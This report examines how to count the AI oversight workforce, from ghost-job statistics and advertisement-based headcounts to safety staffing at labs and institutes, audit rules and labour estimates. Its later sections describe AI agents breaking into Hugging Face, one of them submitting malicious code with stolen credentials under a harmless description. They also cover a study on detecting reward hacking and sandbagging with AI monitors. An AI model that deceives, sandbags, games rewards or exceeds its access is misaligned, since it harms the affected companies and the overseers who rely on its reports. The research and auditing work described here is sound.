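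The agreement with Greenhouse offers only limited reassurance, because Ng counted reviews, not advertisements. Only people who got an interview could write a review, so his data leave out advertisements that led to no interviews. The signs of a ghost job are also ambiguous. In one of his examples, the company didn't call a candidate back for three months and the interviewers asked nothing about competence or salary, which could indicate either a ghost job or a badly run human resources department.

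Larger figures in the press often measure the share of employers that post ghost jobs rather than the share of advertisements that are ghosts. Fortune (2026), for example, cites a survey in which 40% of employers admitted advertising at least one role they didn't intend to fill. The two shares can differ widely. Almost 70% of the companies using Greenhouse posted at least one ghost job in the second quarter of 2024, but only about a fifth of the jobs were ghosts, according to Greenhouse's data.

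Others rely on the age of the advertisement. Baynes, in *Ghost Jobs Are Haunting the U.S. Job Market*, reports that Clarify Capital, a business lender, collected 176,268 listings from Indeed in February 2026 and flagged any that had been up for 30 days or more as a potential ghost job. But Davis and colleagues found that a government vacancy lasted 31 working days on average, or about 37 calendar days. If public employers fill vacancies at a constant rate that gives this average, the 30-day rule would flag more than 40% of their real vacancies on any given day.

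### Are 30% of US job openings fake?

The popular claim that nearly one in three US job openings leads to no hire comes from Escalera (2025), in *The Ghost Job Economy*, published by a company that sells a résumé builder. She subtracted the 5.204 million hires in the JOLTS figures for June 2025 from the 7.437 million openings, and concluded that the remaining 2.233 million jobs, or 30%, "never materialized". Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked the Bureau of Labor Statistics to explain this "persistent 30 percent gap". Fortune repeated the calculation with figures for April 2026.

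The subtraction doesn't work, because JOLTS counts openings on one day and hires over a whole month. The 7.437 million are the jobs that were open on the last business day of June. Many of the people hired in June took jobs that were no longer open by then, and many of the jobs still open would go to people hired in July or August. If hiring is steady and every opening ends in a hire, the two numbers are related like this:

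openings on one day = hires per day × average number of days a job stays open

Employers hired 5.204 million people in 30 days, or about 173,000 a day. At that rate, filling 7.437 million openings would take 43 days. The figures are therefore consistent with every opening being real and taking an average of 43 days to fill.

The industry results show the problem more clearly. Escalera's table gives construction a ghost job rate of −44%, because construction firms hired more people in June than they had openings at the end of it. The number of fake jobs can't be negative, but hires can exceed openings when employers fill jobs in less than a month. At the other end of the range, government had 821,000 openings and 331,000 hires, which she reports as a ghost job rate of 60%. The same figures would also fit real jobs that take 74 days to fill, which is plausible for posts that require formal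 selection or a security check.

Her other high rates were in education and health, information, financial activities and the mixed category "other services". Apart from the mixed category, Davis and colleagues found the same industries slowest to fill vacancies in 2001–2006, before most of the current concern about ghost jobs. Construction was the fastest then, too. Her rates seem to mostly measure how slowly each industry hires.

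Some of the June openings may not be real. If they all were, they would need to last 43 days on average, much longer than the 14 to 25 working days (roughly 16 to 29 calendar days) that Davis and colleagues estimated for 2001 to 2011. Hiring has slowed somewhat, and an Indeed spokesman told Axios (2026) that filling a job takes almost 25% longer than before the pandemic. Ghost jobs might explain part of the remaining increase. If a fifth of the June openings were ghosts, the others would need to last only 34 days on average. We can't tell from the totals for openings and hires which explanation is right.

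It is also unclear how many ghost jobs JOLTS counts. Ng argues that the survey can't verify an employer's intentions, so a company with an advertisement up could report it as an opening. The Congressional Research Service thinks this unlikely if employers answer honestly, since their answers are confidential and can't be used to impress investors or staff. But it concedes that the term "active recruiting" is open to interpretation.

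The Bureau of Labor Statistics checked 91,809 survey reports from June 2021 to May 2022 for companies that had reported the same openings for more than one workplace, and flagged 69 reports, or 0.08%, as likely cases. This is good evidence against double counting but little evidence of whether employers meant to fill the jobs. The survey's response rates have also fallen substantially in recent years, and the bureau says more research is needed on whether this has affected its figures for openings.

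### From advertisements to staff

In a CSET study, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita used advertisements to estimate that 519,000 people in the United States worked in AI development as of March 2026. For each occupation, they took the share of advertisements that their classifier identified as AI development jobs, multiplied it by the number of people employed in that occupation, and added up the results. For example, if 52% of advertisements for data scientists are for AI development, the method counts 52% of employed data scientists as AI developers. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita acknowledge that the assumption behind this method "has not been tested directly for AI roles".

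There is a good reason to doubt it. Employers advertise to replace people who leave and to fill new positions, so a growing role produces more advertisements per employee than a stable one. Suppose an occupation contains two roles with 1,000 staff each. In both, 15% of the staff leave each year and employers replace them. One role also grows by 40% a year, while the other doesn't grow. If employers advertise each job once, the numbers are:

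| | Growing role | Stable role |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at the start of the year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Advertisements to replace leavers | 150 | 150 |
| Advertisements for new positions | 400 | 0 |
| Total advertisements | 550 | 150 |
| Share of advertisements | 79% | 21% |

The growing role has 1,000 of the 2,000 staff but accounts for 79% of the advertisements, so CSET's method would overestimate its staff at about 1,570.

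With the same made-up rates, the 52% of data scientist advertisements would correspond to only 23% of data scientists. Nobody knows the real rates, and the error would be smaller if AI development jobs were growing only slightly faster than other jobs in the same occupation. But AI development jobs have become a larger share of all US advertisements since 2010, so some error in this direction seems likely. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita don't say which years' advertisements they used to calculate the shares, and the choice of years could also make a big difference.

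The estimate could also err in the other direction, because a company may move its existing software engineers into AI development without advertising anything. Unadvertised moves like this are likely to be common in AI governance. In CSET's results, data managers and vice presidents of engineering make up a large part of the estimated workforce but are less prominent in the advertisements. CSET plans to examine whether this difference shows a gap between the workforce employers have and the one they want. It may simply reflect how seldom senior jobs come up, or how often employers fill them without advertising.

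To estimate the number of staff from advertisements, one needs to know at least how fast the role is growing and how many people leave:

staff = advertisements per year ÷ (annual turnover + annual growth)

Assuming again that each hire takes one advertisement, and that turnover is 15% a year, 550 advertisements a year could come from a workforce of 1,000 growing by 40% a year, or from one of nearly 3,700 that isn't growing. For a new occupation such as frontier evaluator, turnover and growth are both uncertain, and a few large recruitment drives could change them from one year to the next.

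The table lists the main errors. Nobody has measured them for oversight jobs, so the last column is an inference from how different employers recruit.

| Error | Direction | Size, where known | Which oversight roles it probably affects most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers hire without advertising | Too few advertisements for the number of hires | About 14% of hires may involve no vacancy at all (Davis and colleagues); more involve no advertisement | Small, new and senior |
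| The online data miss some advertised jobs | Too few advertisements for the number of vacancies | Unknown for oversight; government was among the most under-represented sectors in 2013 (Carnevale and colleagues) | Public-sector |
| One advertisement leads to several hires | Too few advertisements for the number of hires | Unknown | New teams that recruit in batches |
| Employers advertise one job in several places | Too many advertisements for the number of hires | Computer and mathematical jobs were 7% of advertisements but 4% of job changes, partly for this reason (LMIontheWeb) | Small technical fields with remote work |
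| No hire follows the advertisement | Too many advertisements for the number of hires | Around 17–22% of advertisements (Greenhouse); up to 21%, judged from interview reviews (Ng) | Specialised and senior, especially at large employers |
| Analysts subtract a month's hires from one day's openings | Too many apparent ghost jobs | 30% in June 2025, though the same figures fit real jobs that take 43 days to fill | Public-sector and senior, which are slow to fill |
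| Analysts assume that shares of advertisements match shares of staff | Too many staff in growing roles | 57% too many in the example above | New |
| Employers move existing staff into the work | Too few staff in the estimate | Unknown | AI governance, and new teams in existing public bodies |

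## Openings and headcounts at AI companies and specialist evaluators

Several people have tried to count the openings and staff at organisations that develop or test frontier models, often by reading careers pages and staff lists. Their counts include far fewer irrelevant jobs than searches of the whole labour market but involve more guesswork. For example, two estimates of the number of safety staff at OpenAI differ by a factor of eight.

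### Job listings at the AI companies

Denain and Hutcheson (2026) wrote *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The paper analyses the jobs that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and other leading developers had open in early March. Research made up 12% of the openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. The largest category at both was sales and related work, including engineers who help customers adopt the product. Its share had grown over the previous year from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

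The percentages represent small numbers of jobs. OpenAI's 21 openings in chip development made up 3% of its listings, so it must have had around 700 openings in total and about 50 in research. Only some of those 50 would have been safety jobs, because research also includes work to make models more capable.

But a lot of safety work isn't research. Axios reported that Anthropic had 32 openings in July for people to prevent misuse of its models, including an analyst for "Radiological & Nuclear Harms". Most paid in the middle or upper $200,000s. A company could hire many such analysts without raising its research share, and the share would fall if it hired more salespeople.

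Denain and Hutcheson warn that listings don't show how many people a company already employs. A team with 20 openings could be large and growing, or might not exist yet. One listing for a "Research Engineer" could lead to one hire, ten or none. Counting listings could therefore misstate both total hiring and each type of job's share of it. If a company fills several research jobs from one general notice but advertises its sales jobs city by city, research will look like a smaller part of its hiring than it is.

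### Three years of a specialist job board

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, runs a job board for people who want to work on what it considers the world's most pressing problems. Its staff decide which jobs to list. Between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026 the board carried 3,654 advertisements in AI safety and security, from 540 organisations.

| Employer | Advertisements | Most common skill |
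|---|---|---|
| AI companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek) | 645, of which 253 at Anthropic | Information security (49%) |
| Non-governmental organisations | 440 | Research (47%) |
| Public institutions | 386, of which 215 at the UK AI Security Institute | Policy (55%) |
| Universities | 229 | Research (86%) |
| Others, including many small companies | 1,954 | Not broken down |

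Nearly half the advertisements from AI companies listed information security skills. Those jobs matter for safety, but many involve protecting networks rather than testing models. Only 44 of the 3,654 advertisements had a tag for legal skills. The board therefore has very few advertisements for compliance auditors, though 80,000 Hours might miss accounting firms that are hiring them.

80,000 Hours says in *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* that, as a non-profit, it may be best placed to find jobs at other non-profits. It listed an average of 63 AI jobs a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024. If the total of 3,654 covers the same kinds of job, the average since then has been roughly 120. Staff say they have become better at adding jobs over the years, which may explain some of this growth. The job board also includes some invitations to express interest, and it may list some jobs twice.

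### One day's openings at eight organisations

AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* covers the 69 jobs that eight AI safety organisations had open on 17 June 2026. The listings come directly from the organisations' hiring systems, so no editor chose which jobs to include. The sample includes only organisations that publish their openings in a form that software can read.

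Only four of the 69 jobs (6%) counted as early-career, meaning that they had a word such as "intern", "fellow" or "junior" in the title or stated a minimum of no more than two years' experience. Another 46% had a senior title such as "Director", "Principal" or "Head of". About half the jobs gave no clear sign of seniority, and some of those employers might well take a beginner. Eleven advertisements stated a minimum number of years' experience, with a median of four.

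80,000 Hours also found few openings for complete beginners, but few for senior people either. Most of the jobs on its board were for people with one to nine years of experience. Job titles may explain part of the difference, since a 28-year-old can be "Chief of Staff" at a small non-profit.

A snapshot also over-represents jobs that take a long time to fill. Suppose the 32 senior jobs each stay open for 90 days and the other 37 for 30 days. If the organisations always have the same number of each kind open, they will fill 32 senior jobs and 111 others every 90 days. Senior jobs would then be 46% of the openings on any day but 22% of the hires. Nobody has published how long these jobs stay open, so the real difference could be larger or smaller.

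### How many people work on AI safety

The fullest headcount is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which was posted online and includes a table of staff at each organisation surveyed. It estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance research and advocacy. Its estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100.

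The author started each estimate from the organisation's team page, LinkedIn and its staff's publications, then made "an intuitive guess based on this information". For AI companies, the author looked mainly at research agendas and publications, and counted teams that worked full-time on technical safety or interpretability. For non-technical organisations, the author also guessed what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety.

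Most of these 1,100 people don't oversee AI systems. They include theorists, academics who study the insides of models, think-tank researchers and around 80 people at campaign groups. Only three organisations are listed under evaluations: the UK AI Security Institute with 50 people, METR with 31 and Apollo Research with 19. Transluce, listed under interpretability, would add 15. The British, American and European government bodies would add 85 policy staff. The total is about 200 people outside the AI companies, though the list omits large contractors such as Booz Allen.

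Several readers thought the survey's totals were too low. One said that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. Another was surprised by the small figures for Anthropic and DeepMind. The author agreed that these might be too low, partly because the method leaves out staff who spend only some of their time on safety.

A third reader noticed that the author's estimates for past years kept going up. The estimate of technical researchers in 2016 rose from fewer than 50 in the 2022 version to more than 100 in the new one. If the author tends to discover people years after they start, the current figure must be missing many too. The reader put the shortfall at 50–100%, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical staff instead of 600.

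That argument is weaker than it looks, because the author also changed the model. The 2022 version assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily. The new version assumes that each organisation has had its present number of staff every year since it was founded, which raises the older figures. METR, for instance, is counted as having 31 people in every year from 2023, but it gave its size as about 20 in *Head of People*, an advertisement from October 2024. The same assumption leaves out growth within existing organisations, so the survey's growth rate for technical staff, 21% a year, is probably too low.

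In the comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a reader also questioned the figures for some of the broader research centres, and the author accepted that one might be too high. Overall, the total seems more likely to be too low than too high, mostly because of the AI companies.

### Safety staff inside the AI companies

Olson (2026) wrote in a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, that the people working to make AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". Her rough count was 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, according to a summary in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Mentat points out that the count doesn't define safety work.

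The lack of a definition greatly affects these counts. The 2025 survey listed 25 people at OpenAI, 15 of them technical, and 40 at Anthropic. In July 2026, Anthropic told Axios that it employs hundreds of people dedicated to safety. That is also hard to reconcile with Olson's figures, which leave only about 170 for Anthropic, DeepMind and xAI combined. Anthropic may have hired quickly between March and July, but it probably also counts people such as misuse analysts, whom a survey of research teams would not include.

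| Organisation | 2025 survey | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 technical, 10 governance | About 200 in March 2026 (Olson, as summarised by Mentat) |
| Anthropic | 40 technical | "Hundreds" in July 2026 (Axios) |
| Google DeepMind | 30 technical, 10 governance | More than 40 on the safety team (a reader of the survey) |
| METR | 31 | About 20 in October 2024 (METR); 35 in mid-2026 (金融界) |
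| UK AI Security Institute | 50 technical, 25 governance | Roughly 100 in May 2026 (The New York Times); more than 100 technical staff alone (AI Security Institute) |

Staff at AI companies make up much of the pool that outside evaluators could recruit from, so it matters whether that pool contains a hundred people or several hundred.

### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is one of the largest government bodies that test AI models. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts its staff at roughly 100, some of them from the intelligence agencies. AISI mentions "100+ technical staff" and lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately, so its total staff could be well over 100. The newspaper may have left those teams out, or the institute may have grown.

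Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. The survey's author put its staff at 10. The New York Times reports that CAISI will receive about $10 million this year, which would be $1 million per person, so 10 may be too low. If an employee costs $300,000 a year including overheads, the money would pay for at most 33 people, with nothing left for computing.

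The survey's figure of 50 for the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, is the author's guess at how many of the office's staff work on AI safety. The full staff could be much larger. Because the figure is not an official headcount, it is too unreliable to use for planning.

### Do 215 advertisements mean 215 staff?

AISI is one of the few employers whose job advertisements can be compared with its headcount. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it in November 2023. It accounts for 215 of the 3,654 advertisements on the 80,000 Hours board. If it started with no staff and now has 100, it posted more than two advertisements for every person it added.

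Some of the people AISI hired will have left, so this doesn't mean half the advertisements failed. Many employees told The New York Times that they had given up far higher pay for what some called a government "tour of duty", which implies a temporary stay. The table shows the number of advertisements per hire if staff numbers rose steadily from zero until March 2026. The turnover rates and the total of 150 are assumptions, and the total allows for policy and operations teams as well as technical staff.

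| | 100 staff | 150 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements per person added | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Advertisements per hire, if 15% leave each year | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Advertisements per hire, if 30% leave each year | 1.6 | 1.1 |

The number of advertisements is closer to the headcount for technical jobs alone. Of the 215 advertisements, 143 were tagged as research or software engineering, although some of the research jobs were in policy. AISI has more than 100 technical staff. Assuming normal turnover, that suggests close to one hire per advertisement.

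Some errors may have cancelled out. The board's editors may have missed some of AISI's advertisements, and AISI may have hired several people from one advertisement or brought in officials from other departments without advertising on the board. Still, for this employer the advertisements were a reasonable guide to the number of hires, probably correct to within a factor of two.

AISI's advertisements would have been a poor guide to its size. It averaged about 72 a year on the board over the three years. An outsider who assumed that 15% of staff left each year and that the institute grew by 40% a year would have estimated a staff of 130, which is close to the actual number. Assuming the same turnover but no growth, the outsider would have estimated nearly 480.

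### Why METR can't find people

METR had 35 staff in mid-2026, according to 金融界. Its founder, Beth Barnes, says that METR lacks candidates rather than money, and would ideally make the team many times larger. Governments, companies and religious groups had asked METR for help.

The advertisements partly fit her account. METR advertised a research job in March at $285,548 to $503,116 a year, and a copy in Jobera's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026) shows that the notice was still up on 12 June. METR may have failed to fill the job, or it may have kept the notice up to hire several people. By September it was offering more, with a job for a computer forensics specialist advertised at $402,048 to $578,583, according to Ottenheimer's *METR DFIR Role* (2026), a scathing blog post about the organisation.

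These are two different jobs, so the higher pay may not reflect a shortage. METR advertised the second job days after it published an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR may simply have discovered that it needed a new kind of expert.

Another possible explanation is that METR is unusually selective, since an employer that rejects nearly everyone will feel short of talent at any salary. METR tells applicants that its hiring process can include a coding test, take-home work, technical and behavioural interviews and a trial period in the office. The March advertisement was for an on-site job in Berkeley, open to applicants in the United States.

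AISI's record gives this explanation some weight. AISI has about three times as many staff as METR, and most of them can earn no more than £145,000, or about $195,000. In mid-2026 the government advertised even the director's job at only £100,000 to £162,500, according to Jobsgopublic's *Director AISI*. The top of that range, about $219,000, is well below the minimum for METR's research job. So at least a hundred people were willing to do this kind of work, or work close to it, for much less than METR pays. Not all of them would pass METR's tests or move to California, and AISI can offer a role in government, which METR can't.

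But AISI has found recruiting hard too. In 2024 it asked the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, for help. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the people AISI wanted as "some of the most heavily recruited individuals in their fields". AISI and METR offer very different salaries and conditions, yet both have had trouble finding the same sort of person. Experienced evaluators are therefore probably scarce, and METR's standards and location probably make its own position worse.

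A high hiring bar may still be right for METR, which has 35 people and can't supervise many newcomers without neglecting its evaluations. But its hiring experience is a poor measure of how many people could do useful oversight work, because someone METR rejects might be able to run standard tests under supervision elsewhere.

Figures from METR's hiring rounds could help distinguish between the explanations. If very few applicants pass the work tests, either the skills are scarce or the tests are too hard. If people METR narrowly rejects go on to do good evaluations at other organisations, METR's hiring standard is part of the problem. If candidates turn down METR's offers, that would point to competition from the AI companies, especially if the candidates joined one of them.

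Evaluators also lack time, model access and money, and hiring more people would not remove these shortages. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some have had only days to test a model before release, when they used to have weeks. They often share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, was asked to build a harder cybersecurity test and calculated that he would have to buy unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

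### How a thousand people and 100,000 advertisements can both be right

The survey's total of 1,100 people is compatible with the more than 100,000 advertisements a year that Wiese and colleagues counted in the United States alone, because the two figures cover almost entirely different groups. The 80,000 Hours board carried about 1,200 AI safety and security advertisements a year from around the world. Even if the American count included all of them, they would make up only about 1% of it.

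British figures show the same effect. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites a government estimate of 12,500 jobs in the country's AI assurance industry, more than ten times the survey's worldwide total. The paper's examples of organisations in this industry include the Centre for the Governance of AI and Apollo Research, where the survey counts 40 and 19 people respectively. Nearly all of the 12,500 must therefore work elsewhere, and they probably do rather different work.

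The units also differ. The survey counted full-time equivalents, so 1,000 privacy lawyers who each spent one day a week on AI would add 200 to the total, if they were included at all. A search of job advertisements would count each of those jobs in full, but only if it was advertised that year, whereas a headcount includes people who have held their jobs for a decade.

The small counts are the relevant ones for estimating how many people can test frontier models. Outside the AI companies, that number is in the low hundreds. Neither kind of count is much use for estimating the number of compliance auditors, because the survey leaves out accounting and security firms, and those firms' job advertisements may mention only "IT audit".

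### What AI companies could disclose

Companies could replace much of this guesswork with their own records. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures of how far AI is taking over AI research and whether people can still oversee it. They define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap if companies employed fewer researchers, since fewer people would be there to notice mistakes. It could also narrow the gap by freeing researchers from routine work or giving them better tools for checking.

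One of the measures is the number of AI researchers at each company, broken down by seniority and team, such as pre-training or trust and safety. Product, business and legal staff wouldn't count. Companies would also report how widely the researchers' performance varies, using indicators such as salaries or computing budgets. Chan and colleagues rate this as moderately to highly feasible because human resources departments already hold most of the data. But they expect companies to be reluctant, since salaries could attract public criticism and performance targets could reveal research plans. In the meantime, outsiders could estimate some of the numbers from LinkedIn.

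They caution against reading too much into a headcount. It can fall because funding has run out, and it can stay high or even rise while AI takes over more of the work, if the remaining tasks still need people.

Another measure is how researchers spend their time. Software would sort what is on each researcher's screen into categories, such as writing code, designing experiments or reviewing an AI system's output, and the company would report the average share of time spent on each. This monitoring would raise privacy concerns. It would also miss thinking done away from the computer and fail to distinguish careful review from skimming.

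Safety team headcounts would be more useful alongside the share of time staff spend checking the work of AI systems. Suppose one company has 200 people on its safety teams who spend 10% of their time on this checking, and another has 50 who spend 60%. The first company has four times the headcount but the equivalent of 20 full-time checkers, compared with 30 at the second.

Chan and colleagues want companies to start tracking headcount and time use, and non-profits to build the time-tracking software and estimate headcounts from public sources. They also recommend that governments set up confidential reporting. They think the most promising things to report first are spending, computing power, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which an AI system tried to subvert the research. Their suggestions for this first stage don't include headcount or time use.

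A breakdown by team would largely explain why one figure for OpenAI's safety staff is 25 and another is 200, provided the companies agreed on what a safety team is. It would not cover METR, AISI or the audit firms, because the proposal applies only to researchers at frontier AI companies. Outside evaluators would have to publish their own figures, and a useful disclosure would include how many of their staff can lead an evaluation without supervision.

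## How many people the planned audits would need

The number of people outside the AI companies who can test frontier models is in the low hundreds. Whether that is enough depends on how many developers the new rules cover, how often each developer needs an audit or evaluation, and how much labour each audit or evaluation takes. The rules set the frequency, but estimates of the labour have to rely on a handful of published cases.

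### What the rules and pledges require

| Rule or pledge | Latest status | What developers must do | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Hire a third party to audit compliance with their own safety framework | Every year from 2028 |
| Massachusetts Senate bill | In conference committee; lapses after 5 January 2027 | Hire a third party for a compliance audit, and independent evaluators for catastrophic risk | Audit every year; evaluation about every four months |
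| FRONTIER Act | Pending in a House committee | Large developers: compliance audit. Very large developers: also a licensed independent verification organisation | Audit every year; verifier reports at least every six months |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Six companies: hire an external auditor | Once, by 31 December 2026 |

The Massachusetts bill would create the most work, but it may fail within weeks. The Senate passed its AI provisions on 24 July as part of an economic development bill (Mendelsohn 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). The House version has none, and negotiators from both chambers have been trying to reconcile the two since 30 July. In early December, one negotiator said lawmakers might not finish all 12 of the bills then in conference. OpenAI warned that the proposal would cause confusion (Ryan 2026, *OpenAI Warns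 of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*), while Anthropic broke with the other companies (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*).

The law's final wording could change the workload a lot. PYMNTS describes independent evaluators assessing models every four months. But a related text, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224*, requires developers to write their own risk reports and update them at least every 180 days, with a third party auditing compliance once a year. A law that relied on developers' own reports would need far fewer outside evaluators.

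The FRONTIER Act would require annual compliance audits of developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page last listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Irwin thinks it is unlikely to pass this Congress.

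The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give very large developers a year to comply with this second duty after the government first licenses a verifier "with capacity to accept an engagement". This avoids requiring assessments that nobody can perform, but a single verifier with room for one client would start the one-year period for every company in the tier.

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit duties on frontier developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the Illinois law as an example of what this provision is meant to block, so adding the state and federal workloads together would be a mistake.

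The six companies in the White House accord are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan reports that they also agreed to form internal teams by 31 December to monitor model safety. They may therefore be recruiting from the same small pool of people as the auditors they are about to hire.

None of these schemes has a clear test of who is competent to do the work. The FRONTIER Act's compliance auditors would need "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in the technical side of frontier model safety. An accounting firm could arguably meet that condition by contracting with one such expert. Applicants for a verifier's licence would have to list their staff's technical qualifications, but the bill leaves the required standard to later regulations.

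The bill also tells auditors to follow generally accepted methods, although Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. A column on the Illinois law makes a similar complaint. The statute requires an audit but "describes a profession that does not exist", according to Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*

### How much labour one evaluation takes

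This estimate is in person-months, each equal to one person working full time for a month. METR's investigation of the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face is one of the few published cases with staffing details. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. That makes 18 person-days on site, or just under one person-month. If all three worked on nothing else from 29 July until METR published its findings on 26 August, the total was closer to three person-months.

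The investigation covered seven questions about one incident. It did not assess OpenAI's planned fixes or check the company's own account. Evaluating everything dangerous a new model might do would presumably take longer.

The arrangement at Anthropic, where six METR employees have employee-like access, could involve much more labour. If all six worked there full time, they would supply 72 person-months a year. They probably don't, since METR has only about 35 staff and other work to do. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, so the four together could supply anywhere from a handful of people to several dozen. METR is an assessor for both companies, so it has to divide its staff time between them.

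The cost estimates from Brundage and colleagues offer another check. They estimate that the most limited level of audit would cost $300,000–$600,000 and the next level $1 million or more. If a skilled person costs $40,000 a month including overheads, which is roughly consistent with METR's advertised salaries, the first level would pay for 7.5 to 15 person-months and the second for at least 25. Computing costs would leave less money for staff. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits in its investigation, equal to the cost of another ten person-months at this rate.

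### A staffing estimate

The number of people needed is:

staff = developers × person-months per developer per year ÷ (12 × share of time spent on audits)

The share of time allows for training, holidays, research and everything else auditors do.

Suppose six developers are subject to rules like those in the Massachusetts bill. Each year, every developer has one compliance audit that takes 12 person-months and three evaluations that take 18 each. That comes to 66 person-months per developer, or 396 in total. Staff who spend 70% of their time on audits each supply 8.4 person-months a year, so the work requires about 47 people. Around 39 of them would be doing evaluations.

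The next table changes the assumptions.

| Change to the illustrative case | People needed |
|---|---|
| No change | 47 |
| Three developers | 24 |
| Twelve developers | 94 |
| Each evaluation takes 3 person-months | 15 |
| Each evaluation takes 36 person-months | 86 |
| Two evaluations a year | 34 |
| Annual audit only, as in Illinois | 9 |
| Three models per developer, each with its own three evaluations | 124 |
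| Staff spend 50% of their time on audits | 66 |
| Staff spend 90% of their time on audits | 37 |
| Ten developers with an annual audit, four of which also have two evaluations, similar to the FRONTIER Act | 31 |

The estimate depends most on the depth of each evaluation, which has the widest plausible range of any assumption. Three person-months would be about the size of METR's investigation, and 36 would be reasonable for a team that has to study a model's internals and interview staff across the company. Changing only this assumption raises the number of people needed from 15 to 86. The share of time spent on audits could hardly change the number by more than a factor of two, and legislators will decide how often audits happen. They should also specify whether each evaluation covers a developer or a single model, since that could nearly triple the number of people needed.

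Forty-seven people is a lot for this field. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce have about 70 staff between them on the available counts, including managers and support staff, and the example would need 39 evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute is larger, but a government body can't serve as an independent verification organisation.

The formula also assumes that the work is spread evenly over the year. If each evaluation had to be finished in two months, it would need nine people working full time. Evaluations for six developers with the same deadline would need 54 people at once, twice the average of 27. Staggered deadlines would avoid this, although companies may still release models at about the same time. The formula treats people as interchangeable, but a spare biologist can't replace a missing security specialist.

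### How far AI tools could reduce the labour

METR's investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) AI agents searched this material and picked out passages for the investigators to read.

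In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested how well AI models do this kind of work by asking several models to find misbehaviour that METR's human reviewers had already labelled in transcripts. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking (an agent cheating on a task to get a better score) and about 80% of the sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Most of the sandbagging cases were artificial, because researchers had told a model to underperform and then removed the instruction from its reasoning. Naturally occurring cases could be easier or harder to detect.

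When sandbagging is rare, a 5% false-positive rate leaves people with many transcripts to read, most of them false alarms. Suppose an auditor has 100,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain sandbagging. A model with these error rates would flag 80 of those 100 and 4,995 of the others. At 15 minutes each, checking the flagged transcripts would take about 1,270 hours, or eight person-months, compared with 156 person-months to read everything. The model would still miss 20 cases, though, and 15 minutes is optimistic for a transcript of several million tokens.

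Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for jobs where an auditor has to catch nearly every case. To estimate how common it is, an auditor can correct for the known error rates:

true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

If a model with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate flags 8% of transcripts, about 4% of all transcripts contain sandbagging. This estimate can be made without identifying individual cases, but someone still has to label a sample by hand to measure the error rates, and do so again when the models change.

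The people who check the output also need to be skilled. METR reports that one of its AI agents left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two datasets. In a third case, an agent involved in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the AI summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A reader who didn't already understand the attack could easily have accepted that summary. The AI tools also produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to read.

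METR couldn't rule out deliberate deception either. Its analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack.

A simple way to include AI in the staffing estimate is to multiply the labour by:

(1 − s) + s/k + c

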